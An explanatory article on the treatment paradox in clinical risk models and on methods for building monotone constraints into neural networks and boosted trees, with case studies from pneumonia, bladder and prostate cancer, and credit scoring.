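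An analyst who suspects treatment can start by checking treatment records to see whether doctors treated more patients where the risk falls. The guide to the treatment paradox cites a 2021 study by Uffen and colleagues that did this for a quick bedside score used in sepsis, and found that patients with certain scores were more likely to get intensive treatment and fast antibiotics. This shows only that the score triggers treatment. To find out whether the treatment helped, the analyst has to compare treated and untreated patients, who usually differ in other ways.

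Research on dialysis shows how badly such a comparison can mislead. Observational studies had suggested that starting early saves lives. NephJC explains that these studies often grouped patients by when they started dialysis, which excluded those who recovered without it. In the STARRT-AKI trial, 38% of the patients assigned to wait never had dialysis. The records may also lack the detail needed for the check. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of studies that predict heart disease, found that researchers often report treatment in too little detail for others to judge its effect. Treatment columns also don't include aspects of care such as how quickly a nurse came when a patient called.

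Guideline thresholds offer a second check, because biological risk probably doesn't change abruptly at a round number. Economists use thresholds to measure effects with a method called regression discontinuity. *Piecewise monotone estimation in one-parameter exponential family* (2021) gives the example of a scholarship for every student above a certain grade. Students just above and just below that grade are nearly alike, so the difference in how they fare estimates the scholarship's effect. In a hospital, if the share of treated patients jumps from 30% to 80% at a threshold and the death rate drops by 3 percentage points, treatment lowers risk for patients near the threshold by about 6 points.

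That calculation goes wrong if something else changes at the same threshold, for instance if patients also move to a ward with more nurses. A turning point can also fall near a round number by chance. Lengerich and colleagues mention creatinine levels of 3, 3.5, 5 and 6 mg/dL in connection with treatment or risk, and almost any turning point in that range would be near one of them. Comparing countries that use different units could be a stricter test. Many countries measure creatinine in micromoles per litre, where 5 mg/dL is 442, so doctors there would be more likely to act at 400 or 500. If the turning point moves with the units, treatment is a much better explanation than biology.

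Treatment habits vary more than biology does, so comparing different periods or hospitals can help show whether treatment produced the association. If the association is weaker where doctors treat patients more alike, that supports treatment as the explanation. But the kinds of patients a hospital admits and the way it records their data also vary. The three versions of MIMIC provide weaker evidence than data from three separate hospitals would, because they all come from the same hospital and the second version includes many of the same stays as the first.

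A treatment explanation is also hard to test if it can account for any result. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the fading urea pattern to better care, the persistent sodium pattern to continued undertreatment of mild cases, and the growing creatinine pattern to more effective treatment of severe ones. Each explanation is plausible, but together they mean that treatment can explain a pattern whether it fades, persists or grows. The comparison tests the treatment explanation only if someone predicts the change first. For example, someone could predict that the peak will shrink if a hospital starts treating high sodium at 145 instead of 150.

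If treatment caused the reversal, risk should rise with the severity of the disease among untreated patients. Looking only at these patients can mislead, however, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated this in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, using models that correctly predicted risk without treatment. Half the patients in each test group received a treatment that halved their odds of a bad outcome. When doctors chose whom to treat using only the model's own risk factors, untreated patients had 1.01 times as many bad outcomes as the model predicted, so its predictions still looked right. When doctors also responded to a strong risk factor missing from the data, untreated patients had only 0.39 times as many. Including all patients and ignoring treatment gave a ratio of 0.76, which was closer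 to the correct value of 1.

Reweighting the untreated patients did not help, with a ratio of 0.38, because the weights also omitted the missing factor. A real analyst who saw so few deaths among untreated patients with severe readings might conclude that the disease was harmless at that level and that treatment had not affected the curve. The strict treatment rules that produce the clearest jumps also leave the fewest untreated patients for comparison. In another simulation, doctors treated 95% of patients whose risk was above 18%. The model's true AUC was 0.67, but the reweighted estimates averaged 0.57 and varied widely between runs because so few high-risk patients were left untreated.

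Refitting the model on new samples can show whether the association was due to chance, which is common in small samples. In data on births, the risk that a baby's blood would become dangerously acidic rose with the length of the pregnancy, as doctors expected. When researchers drew random samples from those data, the risk instead fell with the length of the pregnancy in 37% of samples of 50 births and in 11% of samples of 1,000. An association that appears again in new samples is probably not due to chance, but it could still be due to treatment.

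### Explanations invented afterwards

The same data on births show how easily an analyst can explain a surprising association. Women with a fever during labour had 14% lower odds of having a baby with acidic blood, although fever should raise the risk. The guide to the treatment paradox gives this as an example of the paradox, because fever can lead doctors to perform a caesarean, which may protect the baby. When the researchers added caesareans to the model, fever was associated with 8% higher odds, which fits that explanation.

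Two other changes removed the paradox. The researchers had defined fever as a temperature of at least 37.8°C. With a cutoff of 38.5°C, fever was associated with 43% higher odds. When they split the women by whether they had received an epidural for pain, fever was associated with 53% lower odds among women who had received one and more than three times the odds among women who hadn't. A researcher who tried only one of these three changes could have reported it as the explanation. The original 14% was also small enough to be due to chance, so there may have been no paradox to explain.

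An assumption can also reverse a result. In a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, men had 84% higher odds of a clot than women, although doctors expected men's odds to be lower. The researchers assumed that family doctors had been twice as likely to refer women, so they halved the weight of the women without clots. Men then had 8% lower odds. Selective referral could therefore explain the surprising result, but the researchers had only guessed the factor of two.

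An analyst can guard against this by first specifying the treatment, which patients get more of it and how large its effect would have to be to explain the association, and then testing that explanation on data that weren't used to come up with it. For the asthma rule, the analyst would check whether asthmatics received more intensive care than equally ill patients, and whether the extra care was enough to prevent about a fifth of their deaths.

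## How monotone constraints work

Suppose experts agree that predicted risk must never fall as a disease gets worse, and want to build this rule into training. In logistic regression, they only have to stop one weight from becoming negative. A neural network is harder to constrain because each feature affects the prediction through many weights. As Mikulincer and Reichman point out in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022), standard training can produce a network that isn't monotone even when the training data are monotone.

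### Weights that are never negative

The simplest method, which dates from the early 1990s, restricts the signs of the weights. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation. With one layer of hidden units, the prediction is

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ σ(zⱼ), where zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ

By the chain rule, a small increase in feature xᵢ, with the other features held fixed, changes the prediction at the rate

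∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ σ′(zⱼ) wⱼᵢ

If no weight is negative and σ never decreases, every factor in this sum is zero or positive, so the total is too. Extra layers only add factors of the same kind. The prediction therefore can't fall as xᵢ rises, even for patients unlike any in the training data.

The most common activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), has no derivative at zero. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) covers such activations by working through the layers in order. If raising a feature doesn't lower any value in one layer, then non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation ensure that it doesn't lower any value in the next. To keep a weight from going negative, a program can train an unrestricted number u and use u², |u| or eᵘ as the weight.

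This method rules out too much. Consider the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This curve rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. It never falls, although one of the network's weights is −1, so a network can be monotone without obeying the rule against negative weights. A ReLU network that does obey the rule can't produce this curve. ReLU is convex because its slope goes from 0 to 1 and never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does feeding one into a non-decreasing convex function. However many layers the network has, its curves can only get steeper or stay equally steep, so they can't level off after rising.

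Real risks often level off, as the urea curve in the pneumonia data did, and a ReLU network constrained in this way can't reproduce that. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, illustrate this with x³ between −1 and 1, which flattens as it approaches zero and then steepens again. A constrained network with 32 hidden units fitted the half below zero hardly any better than one with two.

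Older networks used S-shaped activations, which level off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that networks with these activations are hard to train, because a unit on the flat part of its curve barely responds to changes in its weights. The activations also keep the network's output within fixed limits, so it can't continue a trend beyond them.

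### Designs that can level off

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, solved the problem by combining maximums and minimums. The network computes many linear functions with positive weights, sorts them into groups, takes the largest value in each group and then outputs the smallest of these:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x − tₖⱼ)

Taking the maximum or minimum of non-decreasing functions gives a non-decreasing function. The maximums let the curve get steeper and the minimums let it level off. For example, min(max(0, x), 1) is the curve that rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. (Its constant parts have weights of zero, which Sill's positive weights can approach as closely as needed.)

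Sill also proved that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function whose slopes are bounded. The proof lays a grid over the possible inputs and creates one group for each grid point. Each group outputs the function's value at its point, unless some feature is well above that point, when it outputs a very large number. The minimum across groups then lies between the function's values at the grid points just below and just above the input, and a finer grid brings those values closer together.

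In a test on 196 corporate bonds, Sill predicted credit ratings from ten financial ratios. The best monotone network had a test error of 3.43, compared with 3.77 for the best ordinary network and 4.09 for a linear model. But the firm that supplied the data had not disclosed what the ratios were, so Sill took the direction of each constraint from a linear model fitted to the training data. These constraints could smooth out noise, but they would have preserved any relation that ran the wrong way overall, because correcting it would require taking the direction from a source other than the training data.

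For any input, a single linear function determines the output of Sill's network, so training on that input adjusts only that function. Runje and Shankaranarayana report that such networks are very difficult to train and that people don't use them in practice. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) revives the idea by placing small monotone networks between the maximums and the final minimum.

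Lattices take a different approach. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, store the model's predictions at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. An invented table for age and urea might look like this:

| Predicted risk | Low urea | High urea |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40 | 4% | 12% |
| Age 90 | 10% | 25% |

A patient halfway between the extremes on both features gets the average of the four corners, 12.75%. The model is monotone in both features because the numbers rise along every row and down every column, and training only has to preserve those four inequalities. If the 25% were 14%, the table would still be monotone, but the equivalent formula, 4 + 8u + 6a − 4ua (where u and a run from 0 to 1), would have a negative coefficient. A rule against negative coefficients would therefore needlessly forbid a monotone model.

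Gupta and colleagues first pass each feature through its own monotone curve, so the prediction can bend between the corners. But the table doubles in size with every feature. With 16 features it has 65,536 entries, and with the 46 in the pneumonia data it would have about 70 trillion. Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by stacking many small tables. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) explains that these networks stay monotone because each layer is constrained to be monotone in the previous layer's outputs, which are themselves monotone.

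Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, restrict the slope instead of the weights. They train an ordinary network g whose output is always positive, and integrate it:

f(x) = β + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt

The slope of f is g, so f always rises. It can get steeper or flatter wherever needed to fit the data, and can come very close to level. The computer approximates the integral by evaluating g at a series of points, which adds computation to each prediction.

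Runje and Shankaranarayana return to non-negative weights but mix three activations in each layer. One is ReLU. Another is its reflection, −ReLU(−z), which rises up to zero and then stays level. The last is a bounded function that levels off at both ends. With ReLU in one layer and its reflection in the next, a network can draw the earlier curve using only positive weights:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(−(ReLU(x) − 1))

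The inner ReLU keeps the curve at zero until x is positive, and the reflected one stops it from rising above 1.

Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation isn't necessary, because four layers can approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its reflection. They also showed that plain ReLU works if all the weights are zero or negative. Each layer then reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of layers restores it. The reversals also allow the curve to bend both ways.

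The last of these designs leaves the signs of the weights free and limits how steep the network can be. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in each feature always lies between −λ and λ. They get this by limiting the size of the weights in each layer. Then they add a straight line for each feature in the set S that they want to constrain:

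f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summing over the features in S

The slope in each of these features is now between 0 and 2λ. Abrupt changes, such as the rise in deaths below a systolic blood pressure of 80, require a large λ. The researchers built the design for an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In 2022, the experiment used it to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. Physicists wanted the network to favor unusual collisions, including kinds nobody had yet observed. Training data could not contain examples of those kinds, so the physicists had to specify the preference themselves.

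Most of these networks are still hard to interpret. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes a monotone network in which each connection between units is a curve that people can plot. But the network has many such curves in successive layers, so it is harder to interpret than a GAM with one curve per feature.

### Constraining only some features

Experts rarely know the right direction for every feature, and some features have no single direction. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous when too high or too low. Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore label each feature 1 if the prediction must not fall as the feature rises, −1 if it must not rise, and 0 if the feature is unconstrained. In the first layer, the program replaces each weight w with |w| for features labelled 1 and with −|w| for features labelled −1, and leaves w unchanged for features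 labelled 0. All the later weights must be non-negative because the effects of the constrained features pass through them.

The unconstrained features pass through the same later layers, which can limit the shapes the network learns for them. If every activation were ReLU, the prediction would be convex in these features too. The network could learn that both high and low temperatures are dangerous, but not that risk peaks in the middle of a feature's range. Mixing activations removes this limit. Runje and Shankaranarayana also describe a version that sends the unconstrained features through an ordinary network first. To leave a feature unconstrained, Nolte and colleagues only have to omit it from the added sum. Wehenkel and Louppe let unconstrained features influence both g and β.

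### Penalizing violations

Instead of making violations impossible, researchers can penalize them during training. They might minimize

prediction error + k × average of max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The second term is zero wherever the prediction rises or stays level, and grows with the steepness of any fall. This method works with any network, but the computer can check the slope at only a limited number of points, so the term does not penalize a fall between them.

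In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, Alif and Afrin (2026) tested networks on six prediction tasks, including heart disease and credit. Networks without constraints broke at least one monotonicity rule on 7% to 87% of possible inputs, depending on the task. In all 30 comparisons, penalizing violations at random points across the whole range of inputs left fewer violations than penalizing them only at the records of real people. The penalties made violations rare but never eliminated them, and only networks that were monotone by construction could be certified as monotone.

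Testing random inputs can put an upper limit on how common violations are. If 2,000 random inputs produce none, one can be 95% confident that violations affect no more than 0.15% of possible inputs. But that 0.15% might include a combination of features that is unusual overall but common among the sickest patients.

Alif and Afrin studied networks that several hospitals train together by averaging weights instead of sharing records. Averaging can break a monotone constraint even if every hospital's network satisfies it. For example, ReLU(2x) and −3 ReLU(2 − x) never decrease as x increases, but averaging their weights and constants gives −ReLU(x/2 + 1), which decreases when x exceeds −2. Networks with non-negative weights avoid this problem because the average of non-negative numbers is never negative.

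A penalty can also measure the wrong thing. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, fit a straight line to the network's own predictions for each constrained feature. They sort the cases by prediction and compare each case with the next, penalizing

max(0, Δg − Δf)²

where Δf is the increase in the prediction and Δg is the increase along the line. They report that this improved predictions of ride-hailing trips in Chicago, perhaps because pulling predictions towards a line reduces overfitting. But suppose a network has only one feature, the severity of a disease, and has learned that risk falls in a straight line as severity rises. The fitted line then falls too and matches the predictions exactly, so the penalty is zero. A curve that rises and then levels off would be penalized, although it obeys the rule. This method might smooth a noisy relation, but it can't be relied on to correct one that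 runs backwards.

Comparing neighbours in this way also mixes up the effects of different features, because two neighbouring cases can differ in every feature. Alif and Afrin warn against a similar check, which takes random pairs of people and counts how often the person with the higher value of a feature gets the lower prediction. A strictly monotone model can fail this check for almost half the pairs if its other features matter much more.

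### Checking a finished network

Plotting the prediction against each feature for a few people isn't a reliable way to check that a model is monotone. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) used a monotonicity penalty to train a network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For one defendant, the curves for all four constrained features looked monotone when plotted one at a time. But the network gave a higher score to a hypothetical defendant whose values were equal or lower on those four features and the same on all others.

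Liu and colleagues look for violations across all possible inputs. Each ReLU unit is either off, with a slope of 0, or on, with a slope of 1. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope for a feature is the sum of the contributions from the units that are on. A solver searches for the combination of on and off units that gives the lowest slope, considering only combinations that some input can produce. If the lowest slope isn't negative, the network is monotone everywhere. Otherwise, the researchers increase the penalty and train again.

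Thirty units can have over a billion on-off combinations, although solvers can rule out many at once. Liu and colleagues say that exact answers become impractical when there are too many on-off choices, for example 1,000. They check deeper networks two layers at a time. This is faster, but a network fails the check if any pair of layers is not monotone, even if the network as a whole is.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so this difficulty isn't just a weakness of current solvers. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no method can settle the question for every network in time polynomial in its size. Wurm acknowledges that the ReLU result was already known, but gives a more direct proof and extends it to S-shaped activations, for which the problem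 is at least as hard.

The proof starts with a logical formula and builds a network g that outputs zero everywhere if nothing can make the formula true, and a positive number somewhere if something can. It then adds a feature t, which runs from 0 to 1, and has the network output

ReLU(g − t)

If g is always zero, the output is always zero too, so the network is monotone in t. If g is positive anywhere, raising t there lowers the output. A fast test for monotonicity would therefore also be a fast test for whether a given formula can be made true, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

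The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks may be easy to check. Still, it is a good reason to prefer designs that are monotone by construction, where only the signs of the weights need checking. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) offers a compromise. It keeps the internal values of a complicated network between the outputs of two much simpler networks, then searches for violations using only the simpler networks and repairs the weights until no violations remain. This can provide a full guarantee, but it may restrict the network more than necessary.

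### Trees and single curves

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Programs such as XGBoost limit how each tree can split the patients, because boosted trees have no weights whose signs could be restricted. Suppose a tree splits the patients at a tumour diameter of 3 cm, and the best outputs are −0.4 for smaller tumours and 0.2 for larger ones. The program accepts this split because the output rises with diameter, and would reject it if the outputs were swapped.

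Later splits could still break the rule. If the tree then splits each group by age, an older patient with a small tumour might get 0.3 and one with a large tumour −0.2. The program therefore uses the midpoint of the first two outputs, −0.1, as a ceiling for every patient with a smaller tumour and a floor for every patient with a larger one. Every tree is then monotone in diameter, so their sum is too.

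Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, notes that the guarantee extends to features calculated beforehand. If an average rises with each of a borrower's monthly debts, and the trees' score never falls as that average rises, the score never falls as any of those debts rises. But the scores of such trees go flat beyond the range of the training data, so a very large debt and an enormous one can get the same score even though the model satisfies the constraint.

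To redraw a single curve, statisticians use isotonic regression. If group k has nₖ patients and an observed rate yₖ, the method chooses new values mₖ that

minimize Σ nₖ (yₖ − mₖ)² subject to m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃ ≤ …

GAM Changer's monotone tool does the same with part of a curve. To find the answer, a simple procedure goes through the groups in order. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of patients. If the new average is lower than the value before that, it merges them too. For example, three groups of 100 patients with rates of 20%, 35% and 31% become 20%, 33% and 33%, which removes the small dip but keeps the overall rise.

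With one feature, this takes time roughly proportional to the number of patients. With several features, many pairs of patients have no clear order, since one may be older and the other sicker. Gupta and colleagues say the time can then grow with the fourth power of the number of patients.

### When the data run the other way

Isotonic regression handles small dips well, but it has a different effect when the whole relation contradicts the experts. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, found such a relation in a British trial, where bladder cancer came back less often in patients whose tumours were at a more serious stage:

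| Stage | Patients | Recurrences | Observed rate | Rate if it may not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ta | 204 | 92 | 45.1% | 35.2% |
| T1 | 183 | 52 | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Tis | 48 | 9 | 18.8% | 35.2% |

The merging procedure produces the last column. T1 has a lower rate than Ta, so the two merge at 144/387, or 37.2%. Tis has a lower rate still, so all three merge at 153/435, or 35.2%.

The constraint has erased the effect of stage without reversing it, so experts who believe that a more serious stage means a higher risk get a model in which stage makes no difference. A flat line is the closest a non-decreasing curve can get to these data, because any rise would move it further from them. Abbas and colleagues describe a similar result for stage and two related features: "The constraint does not reorient these three features; it silences them." They used constrained boosted trees with many features,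 where a little of the effect can survive.

The constraint raises the predicted risk for patients with Tis from 18.8% to 35.2%, which may be safer. But if their risk with less treatment were 60% (an invented figure), the new prediction would still be far too low.

An expert who wants the curve to rise has to set a minimum slope. In the design by Nolte and colleagues, replacing λxᵢ with (λ + 0.1)xᵢ would force the prediction to rise by at least 0.1 for each unit of xᵢ. If the data show the opposite trend, they provide no basis for the 0.1, so the expert would have to choose it, as an editor has to choose how far to redraw a curve.

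### What the guarantee leaves open

A monotonicity guarantee compares two patients who differ in one constrained feature and match on all the others. Experts usually mean a different comparison. When doctors say that heavier people are more likely to develop diabetes, they are comparing people whose other features differ too. Suppose a model includes both weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. If two people have the same index, the heavier one is taller. The doctors' belief gives no reason to think that this person is at higher risk, so requiring that predicted risk never fall as weight increases would impose a rule the doctors didn't intend.

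The forbidden effect can also return through a proxy, such as wheezing in the earlier asthma example. If the team trains a logistic regression in which asthma's weight can't be negative, that weight will stop at zero. The other weights then adjust exactly as if the asthma column were missing, so wheezing again seems protective and the model still gives wheezing asthmatics a lower risk. Deleting the asthma term by hand after training avoids this.

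The team could also constrain wheezing, but it would have to identify every proxy and know in which direction to constrain each one. Abbas and colleagues left out features that combined tumour stage with other information, because these could bypass the constraints. Leaving features out works for obvious copies, but a treatment or test that doctors order mostly for serious tumours could carry some of the same information, and experts may not be able to agree on a direction for it.

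A constraint also doesn't show what causes what. Abbas and colleagues state that theirs is not a causal claim and doesn't estimate the effect of any treatment. The experts' belief that worse disease means higher risk is most plausible when all patients receive the same treatment, but an ordinary model predicts outcomes under a mix of treatments. In the invented blood-test example, risk rose with the test result both with and without treatment, yet the observed risk fell from 18% to 13.8%.

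If the groups were equally large, forcing that curve not to fall would replace both values with 15.9%. This is too low for untreated patients with either result and too high for treated ones. The experts were right about the disease, but they applied their rule to a quantity that doesn't have to follow it.

If the model also took treatment as an input, the same rule would do no damage, because the curves for treated and untreated patients would each already follow it. If the rule still flattened a curve in real data, doctors might have had some unrecorded reason for choosing whom to treat.

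## What constraints cost and what the tests can show

Researchers in medicine and finance have compared monotone models with otherwise identical unconstrained ones and found that the constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. These results don't show that imposing the experts' directions is safe, because the researchers tested both models on people whom doctors or lenders had treated in the usual way, and the dispute is often about what would happen if that treatment changed.

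### Making one feature worse at a time

In BOXIT, a British bladder cancer trial, cancers at more serious stages recurred less often. Abbas and colleagues trained boosted trees on 18 features of 435 patients from the trial. They took the expected direction for seven of the features from published guidelines. One was carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease.

To see which directions the unconstrained model had reversed, they devised a counterfactual direction test. For each patient, they changed one feature to the next-worse value in the data (stage T1 instead of Ta, for example), kept everything else the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this over 50 ways of splitting the patients into training and test groups:

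| Feature made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The usual checks did not reveal the reversed directions. The AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The unconstrained model's probabilities were somewhat too high, but correcting them did not fix the directions. A standard chart of the ten most important features didn't help either, because it ranks features by how much they move the predictions, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was in the top ten.

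Recurrence fell as stage rose in these records, which partly explains why the model reversed the effect experts expected stage to have. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as the experts also expected, yet the model lowered its prediction in 19.7% of the tests that raised the number of tumours. Abbas and colleagues call this the decisive result because the model can't simply have copied a backwards pattern from the data.

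That is a little too strong, because a relation that holds overall can reverse in a subgroup, such as older patients with large tumours. But noise is the most likely explanation. Abbas and colleagues cite a standard formula by which a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients. They had enough patients for about five features, and a version of the model with only five scored 0.727, at least as well as the full model.

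The constraints eliminated the violations, but would have done so even if the experts were wrong. A model that gave every patient the same risk would also pass the direction test. The constrained model came close to this for stage, because it pooled the stages instead of reversing their order. Stage fell to 17th of the 18 features in importance, and carcinoma in situ came last.

### How the model kept its accuracy

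Surprisingly, flattening the curve for stage did not reduce the model's performance, even though stage on its own predicts recurrence fairly well in these records. Ranking the 435 patients by stage alone, with the mildest stage as the riskiest, gives an AUC of about 0.61. A flat curve gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.50. According to Abbas and colleagues, the full model made up the difference with its 11 unconstrained features.

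This could be harmless if those features are genuine signs of risk that overlap with stage. But some of them could be proxies for stage or for the treatment it led to. For example, Abbas and colleagues kept a feature for whether the patient had received induction treatment, the first course of drugs after surgery. If doctors gave that treatment mostly to patients with serious tumours, the model could still assign those patients a low risk without using stage.

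The direction test would miss this, because it changes one feature and holds the others fixed. An easy additional check is to average the constrained model's predictions for the patients at each stage. If patients at the most serious stage still have the lowest average, the constraint has not removed the association.

Abbas and colleagues think more aggressive treatment probably produced the reversal, but they couldn't test this. The trial's treatment plan makes their explanation plausible. It recommended six weekly doses of a chemotherapy drug for the 126 intermediate-risk patients, and BCG, an immunotherapy, with three years of maintenance treatment for the 346 high-risk patients (Cox, Saramago and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of Bladder Cancer on UK Healthcare Costs*). Because treatment followed risk so closely, the trial had few equally serious cases with weaker treatment for comparison.

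Selection is another possible explanation. Abbas and colleagues rule it out because the pattern was there before they excluded 37 patients with short follow-up. But BOXIT itself admitted only people at intermediate or high risk. Someone with the mildest stage probably needed another warning sign to qualify, such as an earlier tumour. In the figures from Cox and colleagues, 51% of the intermediate-risk patients had had the disease before, compared with 28% of the high-risk ones. Patients with milder tumours may therefore have been unusually prone to recurrence, whatever treatment they received.

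### Equally accurate models that behave differently

A model can break a sensible rule simply because models that break it fit the data as well as models that follow it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that predict equally well on held-back data. Something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training may determine which model it produces. They found such models in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and models with the same test accuracy behaved very differently on cases unlike the training data.

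They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model has to include the misleading association. Their examples include the pneumonia model and a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer well in the records, but they won't be there if the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient. Retraining with different random numbers wouldn't help, because any model that fits those records well will use the ink.

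If a procedure is underspecified, experts can often get the direction they want without losing accuracy by choosing among equally good models. In a structural conflict, overruling the model should make it less accurate on the records. The bladder data probably involve both problems. When Abbas and colleagues fitted logistic regression instead of trees, carcinoma in situ got a negative weight in all 50 splits, so the association in the records consistently ran in the "wrong" direction. The occasional dips for the number of tumours look more like chance variation in a small sample.

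Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied underspecification with far more data in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used records of 85,432 Americans treated for prostate cancer, three-quarters of whom were alive ten years later. Five clinicians answered a survey about how each feature should affect survival if the others stayed the same. The team used the majority answers and further discussion with one clinician to choose nine features for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. These included age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer.

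Boosted trees trained on 68,345 of the patients broke these rules, even in ranges with plenty of patients. The AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints. The team then trained both versions on smaller samples, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients, where the clinicians' knowledge could make up for the shortage of data, but made no difference to accuracy with larger samples.

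The two models' predictions for individual patients still differed. The gap narrowed as the samples grew, then levelled off above zero, so collecting more of the same records would probably not make the models agree. Because their AUCs are identical, a hospital would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as the clinicians' knowledge of the disease.

### Six clinicians and 216 patients

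Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognize the model that followed their rules. Six clinicians, who did not know how the models differed, compared the two versions on 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw one bar chart per model, showing the five features that had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered predicted survival.

They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), about what chance would give. Their average confidence was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The task should have been easier than usual, because the team had picked pairs of models whose explanations differed more than most.

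Vallon and colleagues emphasize that the clinician chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations for a patient were further apart, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit of distance. This suggests that clinicians can sometimes tell the models apart when their explanations differ strongly, but the experiment was small and only one clinician saw each patient.

The neurologists who preferred constrained rules in the dementia study by Pazzani and colleagues had an easier job because they could read the rules themselves. A bar chart for one man with prostate cancer may show that his stage lowered his predicted survival, but not whether a worse stage would have lowered it further. Clinicians can therefore approve a model's explanations one patient at a time without ever discovering that the model breaks their rules. The direction test is better suited to detecting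 this.

### The price in credit scoring

Lenders have a practical reason to use monotone models, since regulators and customers expect them to justify their decisions. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much the monotonicity constraint reduces predictive performance on five public datasets, using three popular programs for boosted trees. Each constrained model had the same data, features and range of settings as its unconstrained counterpart. Koklev reports AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (higher is worse).

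In this table, the losses with the expected directions are averages over the three programs. For the last column, Koklev deliberately reversed every direction, using only one of the programs:

| Data | Training cases | Features constrained | AUC loss | Rise in Brier score | AUC loss with directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
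| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Borrowers in financial distress | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

The largest AUC loss for any single program was 2.9%, on the Polish data. On the German loans, one program did slightly better with constraints. The losses are percentages of the whole AUC, including the 0.50 that guessing would achieve, so they understate how much of a model's advantage over guessing is lost. If an AUC of 0.80 falls by 2.9%, to about 0.777, the model loses nearly 8% of that advantage.

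The Polish results also show that AUC can miss a large drop in performance. Fewer than 5% of the companies went bankrupt, and the constrained models did 14% to 16% worse on a measure that focuses on finding such rare cases. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of that size. With so many financial ratios, some of the constrained directions may also have been wrong, or right only over part of a ratio's range.

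Constraints reduced predictive performance only slightly elsewhere, partly because of how Koklev chose them. Koklev started from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked each constraint's direction against the training data, and left a feature unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. This procedure is sensible for a lender who wants smoother curves, but it tends to exclude the cases in which experts and data disagree. The pneumonia team would probably have left asthma unconstrained under the same procedure, because its data contradicted the doctors.

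### Forcing the wrong direction

Reversing the directions lowered AUC by 8.6% on average, roughly ten times as much as imposing the expected ones. Koklev takes this as support for the economic reasoning behind the original directions. Vallon and colleagues ran a similar check on the prostate data and found that reversed constraints made the model less accurate at every sample size. They conclude that constraints must come from reliable knowledge.

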